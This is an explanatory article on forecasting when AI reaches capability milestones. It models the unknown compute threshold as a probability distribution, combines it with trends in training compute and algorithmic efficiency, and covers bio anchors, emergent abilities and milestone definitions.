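# Modeling Unknown AI Capability Thresholds as Probability Distributions over Effective Compute

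## Why a compute trend needs a threshold distribution

Developers train a modern AI model by running it on a huge number of examples and adjusting its internal settings as it goes. This takes arithmetic, and the amount used in the largest training runs has grown along a fairly smooth curve since about 2010. Forecasters can extend that curve, and many would like to use it to date future capabilities, such as the year in which AI could replace a software company's programmers. To do that, they also need to know how much arithmetic the capability requires, which nobody knows. One approach is to put a probability distribution over the possible amounts, then use the curve to convert those amounts into dates.

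A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. (FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine works.) GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates that the largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all.

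Those numbers are enough to estimate when a training run would reach 10^30 FLOP. Such a run would use 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's, an increase that takes about 4.7 years at fivefold annual growth. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so the trend reaches 10^30 in early 2030. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate runs from fourfold, which would move the date to about the start of 2031, to sixfold, which would move it to late 2029. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

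Even if the extrapolation is exactly right and somebody finishes a 10^30 FLOP training run in the spring of 2030, we can't tell from the curve whether the resulting model could replace a company's programmers or run a research laboratory. The curve would look the same if 10^27 FLOP were more than enough for either job, or if 10^40 were too little.

### Powers of ten, and probabilities for a fixed number

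The candidate thresholds differ so much that forecasters measure compute in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 4 OOM is a factor of 10,000. GPT-3 and Grok 4 are about 3.7 OOM apart, and fivefold annual growth is 0.7 OOM a year. On a log scale, the step from 10^27 to 10^28 is as wide as the step from 10^40 to 10^41, although the second adds ten trillion times as many operations. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, so the time needed to reach a known amount of compute is the distance to it in OOM divided by the growth rate in OOM per year.

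Raw compute alone is a poor guide to capability, because algorithms improve. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent gain, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Forecasters therefore usually work with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. A capability threshold is the smallest amount of effective compute at which AI reaches a stated capability.

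A capability threshold presumably has one fixed value, and a threshold distribution describes what we know about that value. In the same way, an engineer who has never looked up the length of a certain bridge can give even odds that it is under 400 metres, without supposing that the length is random. A threshold distribution assigns a probability to each range of FLOP. The probabilities add up to 100%, though some of the total may be set aside for the possibility that the threshold is more compute than anyone will ever have. The 10th percentile is the amount of compute with a 10% chance that the threshold lies at or below it, and the median is the 50th percentile.

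We have more data on the compute trend than on the threshold for a capability that no model has. Epoch AI's analysis of training times alone draws on 38 models. For the threshold, the only data are amounts of compute that have not been enough, so two careful people can hold different distributions over it without any measurement so far proving either of them wrong.

### Three parts and a toy case

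Every model of this kind has a threshold distribution, an input trend (the path of effective compute over time) and a rule that the capability arrives when the trend crosses the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, put this rule in terms of money for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*. In his version, the capability arrives when AI labs can afford the necessary training run.

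In symbols, let T be the threshold and C(t) the effective compute available in year t, both as powers of ten. Then

P(capability by year t) = P(T ≤ C(t)).

The right-hand side is the share of the threshold distribution that the trend has already passed.

A toy case makes this concrete. Let the largest run stand at 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2026, which is about where fivefold growth from Grok 4 would put it, and let it grow by 0.7 OOM a year, so that C(t) = 27 + 0.7 × (t − 2026). Hold algorithms fixed, so that compute and effective compute are the same thing. And let a forecaster believe that the threshold for some capability is one of three values, with these invented probabilities:

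| Possible threshold | Probability | Distance from 10^27 | Date of crossing | Chance of arrival by that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 30% | 3 OOM | spring 2030 | 30% |
| 10^34 FLOP | 40% | 7 OOM | start of 2036 | 70% |
| 10^41 FLOP | 30% | 14 OOM | start of 2046 | 100% |

The median threshold is 10^34 FLOP and the median date is 2036. The probability-weighted mean of the three thresholds is 3 × 10^40 FLOP, which is the largest threshold multiplied by its 30% probability. The other two are too small to change the rounded result. Forecasters in this field therefore quote medians or average the exponents.

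Each extra OOM in the threshold costs a little over 17 months. The forecaster's three guesses span 11 OOM, so the dates span nearly 16 years, even though the toy trend has no uncertainty in it at all. If the growth rate is allowed to vary over Epoch AI's interval of fourfold to sixfold, the first date shifts by about a year from one end to the other and the last by about five. (That interval describes past growth. Future growth could fall outside it.)

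The 2046 row also shows that a straight-line trend eventually becomes infeasible. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. After twenty years at that rate, a run that once cost $100 million would cost more than $7 million trillion, tens of thousands of times the annual output of the world economy. Real models slow the growth well before then. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, the best-known example, capped spending on a run at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, according to Epoch AI's visual summary. With such a cap, some thresholds are not reached this century, and the probability of arrival levels off below 100%.

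The crossing rule is a strong assumption too. Karnofsky points out that besides obtaining processing power, a lab has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model enough tries at the task, and that the last of these could be prohibitively hard. Cotra expected the rule to overstate the probability of arrival in the near term, because the forecasting model leaves out bottlenecks such as regulation, and to understate it far in the future, because by then researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

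### From one number to a distribution

The older forecasts used a single number, the speed of the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked on this estimate for decades, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how it changed. In the early 1970s, he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at 10^12 operations a second. In the mid-1980s, he started over from the retina, whose work seemed to need 10^9 operations a second, and scaled up by the number of neurons. That gave 10^13 operations a second for the whole brain, and a date of about 2020 or 2030 for a $10,000 computer of that power.

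In the 1990s Moravec scaled by volume instead. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, according to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, and so the figure became 10^14, with a $1,000 machine due by about 2030. (A later summary by the forecasting group behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives different dates for what seem to be the same two predictions, 2010 and then 2040.)

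The inventor Ray Kurzweil used 10^16 calculations a second as the computing power needed to match the human brain. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, projects that this much computing power will cost $1,000 by around 2023. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil granted that the hardware was the less controversial part and that people doubted whether the software would follow.

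These estimates range from 10^12 to 10^16, a spread of 4 OOM. In Moravec's early chart, the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade, and at that rate a 4 OOM drop takes twenty years. The uncertainty was always there, but it appeared as revisions and disagreements, each with a confidently stated date, and nobody had written it down as a distribution.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, published a probability distribution over dates in a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. Legg had concluded that computer power was unlikely to still be the obstacle and that the open question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Carl Shulman objected in the comments that people with comparable knowledge would probably disagree, and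 that Legg needed to explain why they were wrong if he put 90% on so narrow a window. Such disputes are hard to settle with only a distribution over dates, because it does not separate the forecaster's view of how much compute is needed from their view of how fast compute will grow.

Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), separated them and estimated a different quantity. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how many operations per second it takes to *run* something like a brain. Cotra asked how many operations in total it takes to *train* a model whose impact would match the Industrial Revolution's, given the algorithms of 2020. Cotra weighed six hypotheses, drawn from the brain, the genome and evolution, and combined them into one distribution. The distribution was very wide. Even within the family of hypotheses Cotra trusted most, medians ranged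 from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, depending on one parameter that Cotra called the biggest source of uncertainty. After combining the distribution with projections of prices, spending and algorithms, Cotra chose a median date of 2050, a round number meant to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Later models kept the threshold but changed other parts of the forecast. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Model also has this loop, but it bases its threshold on trends in benchmark results, which its developers consider better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

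### Thresholds that legislators choose

Legislators choose the compute thresholds used in law and can change them. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026), and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has proposed lowering the 10^26 threshold to 10^25 since June 2026, and that McCandlish argues the higher figure on its own can miss capable models. Amending a statute does not change the compute needed to reach a capability, though better algorithms can reduce the raw FLOP required.

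A compute trend is enough when the threshold is set by law. Epoch AI projects how many notable models will exceed a given amount of training compute by 2030, using only assumptions about investment in the largest run, the number of models per year and how many of them come close to the largest. It can still be uncertain whether a particular model exceeds the threshold. Developers often keep their compute figures secret, so Epoch AI has had to estimate them for some language models from benchmark scores. McCandlish's disclosure leaves similar doubt because it covers "most" of the year's Claude models. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest ones may well have used more than 10^26.

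### What the method has to answer for

The effective compute needed for a capability is not known in advance, so a forecast of when it will arrive can only be as good as the probability distribution over that threshold. Forecasters cannot derive this distribution by counting past cases, because each capability is new when it arrives. They have to rely on other evidence they consider relevant, so two forecasters who agree completely on the compute trend can still predict dates decades apart.

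Even when the threshold distribution is wide, the compute trend still affects how soon the threshold is likely to be crossed, though it may not single out a likely year. If the probability is spread evenly over the 14 OOM above 10^27, growth of 0.7 OOM a year covers 5% of the probability annually, and no year stands out. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, by Karnofsky, takes a modest view of what to expect, as its title suggests. But the growth rate can change a forecast by years. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten looked back at Cotra's forecast and attributed most of its error to the growth of effective compute, which had been about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had assumed 3.6-fold. Crossing 12 OOM would take about 12 years at the actual rate and about 22 at the assumed one.

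## Deciding which capability counts as the threshold

AI Futures Project reports that AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. These dates are 69 years apart even though the two wordings look nearly equivalent, since a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. Distributions over compute also depend on how the capability is defined. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that "human-level AI" needs less than 10^32 FLOP, the forecast can't be right or wrong until they specify what the AI has to do and what help it gets.

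### Milestones in use

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Defining the milestone by its consequences avoids arguments about whether the AI has feelings or is one program or many, but Cotra conceded that it also makes the milestone less concrete. To have something to estimate, Cotra imagined a virtual human who could do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person, and judged that this would be enough to transform the economy, though perhaps more than necessary.

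The estimate depends only loosely on how the capability is defined. A note in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* suggests that Cotra would have used the same biological comparisons for somewhat different definitions. Karnofsky applied them to another milestone, AI that automates the work of advancing science and technology. If a distribution stays the same when the capability changes, it describes a family of related capabilities and should be wide enough to cover the differences between them.

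*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines its thresholds by tasks instead of growth. 20%-AI can readily perform 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, by economic value, and 100%-AI can readily perform all of them. AI Futures Project's first milestones are defined by jobs at an AI company. An Automated Coder can replace the coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher can replace the researchers as well. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), matches the best experts at virtually all cognitive work.

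| Milestone | Main conditions | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Many copies of the model are in use | World output doubles in about two and a half years |
| 20%-AI and 100%-AI | Under a year of engineering per task, at a profit | Trials on a sample of the economy's tasks |
| Automated Coder | Runs on 5% of the company's compute | The company works as fast without human coders as it would with human coders and no AI |
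| Superhuman AI Researcher | Runs on 1% of the company's compute; also qualifies as an Automated Coder | AI picks and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
| TED-AI | Three months' preparation, with a large tech company's resources | AI can take over 95% of US remote jobs, though not all at once |

Nobody is likely to run most of these tests. A company won't dismiss all its coders to test a model, and growth statistics would miss a transformative model that regulators kept off the market. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers a rougher test for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The test is whether a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is easier to apply because managers can state a preference without firing anyone, but they could be mistaken.

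### Conditions hidden in a definition

Davidson's median requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 10^36 FLOP, which, like Cotra's estimates, assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became 1,000 times as efficient, the same capability would take 10^33 raw FLOP, so comparing the original figure with a new model's raw FLOP would be off by 3 orders of magnitude.

A threshold defined by the share of tasks AI can automate must also specify which year's tasks count. Davidson suggests that we may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, when most of them farmed, using machines that came nowhere near automating everything. If the base year moves, the tasks AI takes over can drop out of the economy, and the remaining tasks become the new 100%. AI Futures Project keeps the base year fixed by imagining the AI dropped into the present day.

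The definitions also differ in how much help the AI gets. Davidson's "readily" allows up to a year of engineering and rearranging workflows for each task, while TED-AI gets three months of preparation, so the same model could pass one test and fail the other.

Having more compute to run a model lowers the training threshold, because developers can let a weaker model reason at length, or make many attempts and keep the best. Davidson thought that a large stock of computers for running models could bring full automation of AI research forward by about five years if the training requirement was 10^36 FLOP. AI Futures Project limits the compute for running TED-AI, which must be able to do any 10% of the remote jobs using half of the AI computing power in the United States.

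AI may also be able to do a task without being used for it. Davidson expected about three years between 20%-AI and 100%-AI, but about ten years for use to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, because of slow adoption, political resistance and caution. Training compute affects ability, so a threshold distribution is better justified when the milestone is an ability rather than a level of use. But people often have to infer ability from use. Davidson, for example, reasoned that AI with an economic impact below $100 billion a year probably couldn't readily do even 1% of tasks. That estimate would be too low if customers were slow to adopt AI that already worked.

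### Not knowing where the curve lies, and a curve that rises slowly

Suppose someone has defined the capability and written a test for it. Models will probably complete more of the test's tasks as effective compute grows, so the threshold is the amount of effective compute at which they reach a stated level, such as 80% of tasks completed.

A simple S-shaped (logistic) curve shows how much the level matters. Let m be the exponent at which half the tasks succeed, and w the number of OOM over which success climbs from 10% to 90%. The threshold for a required success rate L is then, as a power of ten,

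T(L) = m + (w/2) × ln(L / (1 − L)) / ln 9.

With the midpoint at 10^30 FLOP, a fast climb and a slow one give these thresholds:

| Required success rate | Climb takes 2 OOM | Climb takes 6 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10^30 | 10^30 |
| 80% | 10^30.6 | 10^31.9 |
| 90% | 10^31 | 10^33 |
| 99% | 10^32.1 | 10^36.3 |

Raising the requirement from 50% to 99% moves the threshold up by 2.1 OOM on the fast curve and 6.3 OOM on the slow one. At the growth rate of 0.7 OOM a year used earlier, this delays reaching the threshold by three years on the fast curve and nine on the slow one.

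The table takes both curves as known exactly, so none of this movement comes from uncertainty. A threshold distribution adds our uncertainty about m, and that uncertainty could be large even if performance jumped from 0% to 100% at a single point. So a 30% probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough doesn't mean that a model trained with that much compute will do 30% of the work, since it could do all of it or almost none.

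Not knowing how steep the curve is can widen the distribution over the threshold. At a required success rate of 50%, steepness drops out of the formula and has no effect. At 99%, not knowing whether the climb takes 2 OOM or 6 adds 4.2 OOM of uncertainty. Forecasters who require near-perfect reliability should therefore use distributions that are wider, as well as centered on higher compute.

### Whether abilities appear abruptly

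Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, plotted the results of several model families against training compute. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute, then rose well above chance. GPT-3 models could barely do three-digit addition until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The compute at which different abilities emerged spanned 4.4 orders of magnitude, from 9 × 10^19 FLOP for adding eight-digit numbers with written working to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Word in Context, a test of word meanings.

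These figures are less precise than they appear. Google's LaMDA models needed 10^23 FLOP for the same arithmetic test, more than four times as much as GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues cautioned that better data can lower the scale at which an ability appears. Developers also train only a few model sizes in each family. Google's PaLM improved sharply on Word in Context between models trained with 3 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range, which spans nearly one OOM.

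Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute the jumps to how researchers score answers. If a five-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, and errors are independent, a model that gets 50% of digits right scores 3%, one that gets 80% right scores 33%, and one that gets 95% right scores 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted correct digits instead, progress on addition looked gradual, according to Quanta Magazine.

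Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this. On six of their tasks, the probability that models gave to the right answer improved while accuracy was still near chance. But they pointed out that scores also jump on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer that one wrong digit would make incorrect. They also said that the smoother measure had not helped them predict where accuracy would rise sharply.

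The right metric for a threshold forecast depends on the milestone. A company can't replace its programmers with a model that gets 95% of each program right if errors in the other 5% stop the program from running. An all-or-nothing score may be what the milestone requires, and a smooth score is useful mainly if it gives warning that the threshold is about to be crossed. Averaging over questions can also hide progress. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that as models grew, performance on hard questions first fell while performance on easy ones rose, which kept the total flat. The total began to rise once performance on easy questions, after a decline of its own, started to improve steadily. They used the separate trends to predict the scale at which this would happen.

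In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replaced compute with pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight datasets, but on the other four, which held exam questions and maths problems, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. The turning point remained when the researchers also scored the two exam datasets with continuous metrics. One of those metrics had been improving before the turning point, but they argued that this didn't necessarily mean the models were getting better at the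 task.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small models that had to recall sequences. One ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 and another at slightly above 0.1, nearly regardless of model size. These values don't carry over to other experiments, since loss depends on the data. A sharp threshold in loss also corresponds to a range of compute, because the same compute can produce different losses depending on how developers divide it between model size and data.

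Random variation between training runs blurs the threshold further. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different random starting points. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that generalised well and one that failed, and the clusters stayed separate under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, even though a plot with one run per size could show a sudden jump.

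Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5. They made 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version, each with different random weights in its final layers, and continued training them on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version reached roughly that level or better on the same mixture. The failed copies lacked mainly the ability to answer in multiple-choice format, which is a far more limited capability than replacing a research staff would require.

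In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism behind emergent capabilities in models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts per size. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, all ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, while some smaller ones never did. A model gained the ability when it learned which earlier words to draw on. Copying the learned attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump in performance recovered most of the missing performance.

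At least some small skills arrive abruptly, at an amount of compute that depends partly on luck. The definition of a threshold therefore needs to specify what share of training runs must succeed, as well as the success rate on tasks, and one failed run doesn't prove that the amount of compute was too small. AI may still approach a broad milestone gradually. If a job needs 200 skills and each appears suddenly at a different amount of compute, the share of the job that AI can do rises fairly smoothly, but AI can't fully automate the job until it has the last skill.

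### When no amount of compute is enough

The curve may also level off below the required success rate and so never reach it. In a small example from Zhao and colleagues, one-layer models had perfect accuracy on additions of familiar length but never generalised to longer ones, however wide the researchers made them, so extra compute spent on width alone would never have been enough. Deeper models could generalise to longer additions.

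Cotra put about 10% probability on requirements above every biological estimate. Cotra argued that even conservative estimates might fall short, either because training methods might get stuck on poor solutions at any scale or because the estimates might be too small. Only the first problem would make the threshold infinite, but the two can look the same on a chart that ends in 2100. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project finds it especially plausible that current systems are limited in learning continually on the job and in learning from little data, but he doubts that AI needs either ability to speed up AI research dramatically.

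Doubts that scale would be enough have proved wrong at least once. After GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be at fault. PaLM later passed with about eight times GPT-3's compute and without the major architectural change they had proposed. This is a reason to keep the "no amount" share modest, but one example doesn't show that scale will produce every capability.

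If q is the share set aside and G(C) is the distribution over finite thresholds, the probability that an amount C is enough becomes (1 − q) × G(C). If the finite part is spread evenly over the 14 OOM above 10^27, as in the earlier example, the median threshold is 10^34 FLOP with q at zero, 10^34.8 with q at 10%, and 10^36.3 with q at 25%, the most that Cotra thought clearly defensible. With q above 50%, there is no finite median.

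The size of q also depends on which algorithms the definition allows. Someone can believe that no amount of compute would suffice with 2020 methods and still expect the capability by 2035, because researchers might invent a method that works. Effective compute represents that case badly, since no multiplier for better algorithms can turn an infinite compute requirement into a finite one.

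## Measuring effective compute and its growth

When the compute requirement is finite, a forecaster needs a value for the multiplier that stands for better algorithms. Effective compute in year t is

E(t) = C(t) × S(t).

Effective compute is the product of C and S, where C is physical training compute, the FLOP a developer uses in training, and S is algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in the base year. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so growth rates in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year add. If physical compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year and efficiency by 0.4, effective compute grows by 1.1.

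A developer can count C, but measuring S requires comparing two algorithms. Researchers pick a level of performance, find out how much compute an old algorithm and a new one each need to reach it, and divide the old algorithm's compute by the new one's. "Algorithm" here covers the design of the model, the training procedure and often the choice of training data.

A model's effective compute is the amount of compute that the base year's algorithms would have needed to match it. Davidson (2026) illustrates the calculation with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. From the scaling curve of its 2025 algorithms, the company estimates that those algorithms would have needed about 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. With 2025 as the base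 year, S in 2026 is therefore 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3. Physical compute tripled, while effective compute rose tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP.

### Two sets of books

Let T be the threshold in FLOP, assuming the base year's algorithms. The capability arrives when effective compute E(t) reaches this fixed threshold, so E(t) ≥ T. Dividing both sides by algorithmic efficiency S(t) gives C(t) ≥ T / S(t), where physical compute C(t) grows and the threshold falls. The two inequalities are equivalent, so they give the same date. Comparing effective compute with the falling threshold would count algorithmic progress twice.

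Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold:

| Version | Gap closes each year by | Time to cross 3 OOM | Time to cross 10 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, effective compute grows 15-fold | 1.18 OOM | 2.6 years | 8.5 years |
| Threshold falls threefold, physical compute grows fivefold | 1.18 OOM | 2.6 years | 8.5 years |
| Mixed: threshold falls threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold | 1.65 OOM | 1.8 years | 6.0 years |

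The mistake is easy to make because a published threshold may already include the progress its author expected. A subtler version occurs when a new model does surprisingly well for its FLOP and a forecaster both raises S and lowers the threshold in physical FLOP. Either change alone could account for the result, but making both counts the same observation twice. Mismatched base years cause the opposite error. For example, comparing a threshold for 2020 algorithms with a new model's raw FLOP leaves out the progress since 2020.

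### How fast algorithms have improved

The first well-known measurement came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found how much compute newer designs needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. The result depends on the starting point, though. The factor would have been 30 if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes through the data.

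For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used a statistical model instead of retraining old systems. They started from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D grow:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β.

They then replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year, and fitted the equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. A similar analysis of image recognition found a halving time of nine months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

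The method uses hundreds of models that weren't trained for the purpose. But it treats whatever model size and data can't explain as the effect of time, and it leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents changed over the years. These predicted held-out results about as well as the version they chose, so they couldn't tell from the data whether algorithms act as a plain multiplier.

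Other researchers have measured S on capability scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale and estimates the capability gained per unit of log compute with the algorithm fixed, and the capability gained per year with compute fixed. Dividing the yearly gain by the gain per unit of log compute converts a year of research into compute. The yearly gain is 0.30, and the gain per unit of log compute is 0.18 when estimated from LLaMA, Meta's open model family, so a year is equivalent to 1.67 units of natural log, or about a fivefold increase in compute. Using LLaMA 2 instead gives a fourfold increase, with an interval from 1 (no progress) to 10. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a similar method in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and got 3.5-fold.

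Physical compute is better measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts its growth at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, in line with Epoch AI's figure, and algorithmic gains at roughly two- to sixfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses fourfold for physical compute and, as a deliberately conservative figure, tenfold for effective compute. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guessed that physical growth would slow from 4.5-fold to about 3.5-fold. On algorithms the spread is much larger, with *The Closing Window* (2026) citing estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. Holding physical growth at fivefold, the choice of S has these effects:

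| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute | OOM per year | Time to cross 12 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 1.0 | 12 years |
| 2.7-fold | 13-fold | 1.1 | 10.6 years |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 1.5 | 8.1 years |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | 2.5 | 4.8 years |

By comparison, varying physical growth across Epoch AI's interval of fourfold to sixfold changes the second row only from 11.6 years to 9.9. So most of the uncertainty in the input trend comes from S, and a low guess at S caused much of the error in Cotra's 2020 dates. About 13-fold a year, or 1.1 OOM, is a reasonable working figure for pretraining alone. The highest estimates probably include other kinds of gains.

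### Gains that depend on scale

The formula treats S as a function of time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether S also depends on C. They took a small modern language model, removed innovations one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (an older design that reads text word by word) to the transformer used in today's models, gave a 7.9-fold gain. This is less than the 21.7-fold gain found by multiplying the separate gains, because some improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for innovations they didn't test, the total was 76-fold, while Ho and colleagues' trend implies 22,000-fold over the same period.

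Much of the gap closes at larger scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimate total progress of 3,360-fold. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data account for 88% of that progress on a log scale. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters, and the total is sensitive to how LSTMs scale. However, they directly measured the growth of the transformer's advantage with compute.

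A little algebra shows why such an advantage grows. Leave aside the part of the loss that no model can remove, and suppose that the old algorithm's loss falls as C^−α and the new one's as C^−β, with β larger than α. Then the compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one, divided by what the new one uses, is proportional to

C^(β/α − 1).

If β is 10% larger than α, every extra OOM of physical compute adds 0.1 OOM to S even if nobody invents anything, so 10 extra OOMs multiply S by ten.

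This means the choice of base year affects the measured growth in effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout, so by that measure the growth rate is zero. A threshold of 10^36 FLOP "with 2020 algorithms" refers to a training run that nobody will ever carry out. Converting it into a run with 2030 algorithms requires knowing how both sets of algorithms behave at a scale where neither has been tried.

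Davidson thinks the problem is smaller in practice, because AI companies probably compare each model with the previous year's algorithms rather than those of 2012. In the earlier example, he supposes that the company retrains with 2026 algorithms but only 10^25 FLOP, and that the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result. The gain is 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. Davidson wants the lower figure because he is asking what happens if AI improves algorithms while compute stays fixed. The higher figure is right for a forecaster who extends a trend in which compute keeps growing, until that growth stops.

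Another reason to expect C and S to slow together is that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency eventually grows in proportion to the compute available for experiments, so if all compute growth halves, effective compute growth halves too. They concede that the model leaves out research labor, including any that AI might supply. But if they are even partly right, slow compute growth would tend to come with slow algorithmic progress, and drawing C and S independently would make the range of dates too narrow.

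### What one number leaves out

The value of S always depends on which measure of performance is used. In August 2026, AI Futures Project called it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines how capable a model is. Instead of effective compute, its model now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

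Underneath, the two are the same quantity in different units. AI Futures Project defines ECI as a linear function of log effective compute, fixed so that the level in August 2026 is 161 and the current growth rate is 15 points a year. If g is the current growth of effective compute in OOM a year, then

ECI(t) = 161 + (15 / g) × [log E(t) − log E(August 2026)],

with logs to base 10. At 1.1 OOM a year, each OOM is worth about 13 points.

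The advantage is that a forecaster sometimes doesn't need to know g. For example, a hypothetical threshold of 200 points is 39 points, or 2.6 years, away at the current pace, whether effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year or by 2. But if the pace changes, the forecaster needs to know how much of the growth came from hardware and how much from algorithms. If physical compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at their previous rate, the wait would be 6.8 years if that rate were 2.7-fold a year, and 4.9 years if it were sixfold.

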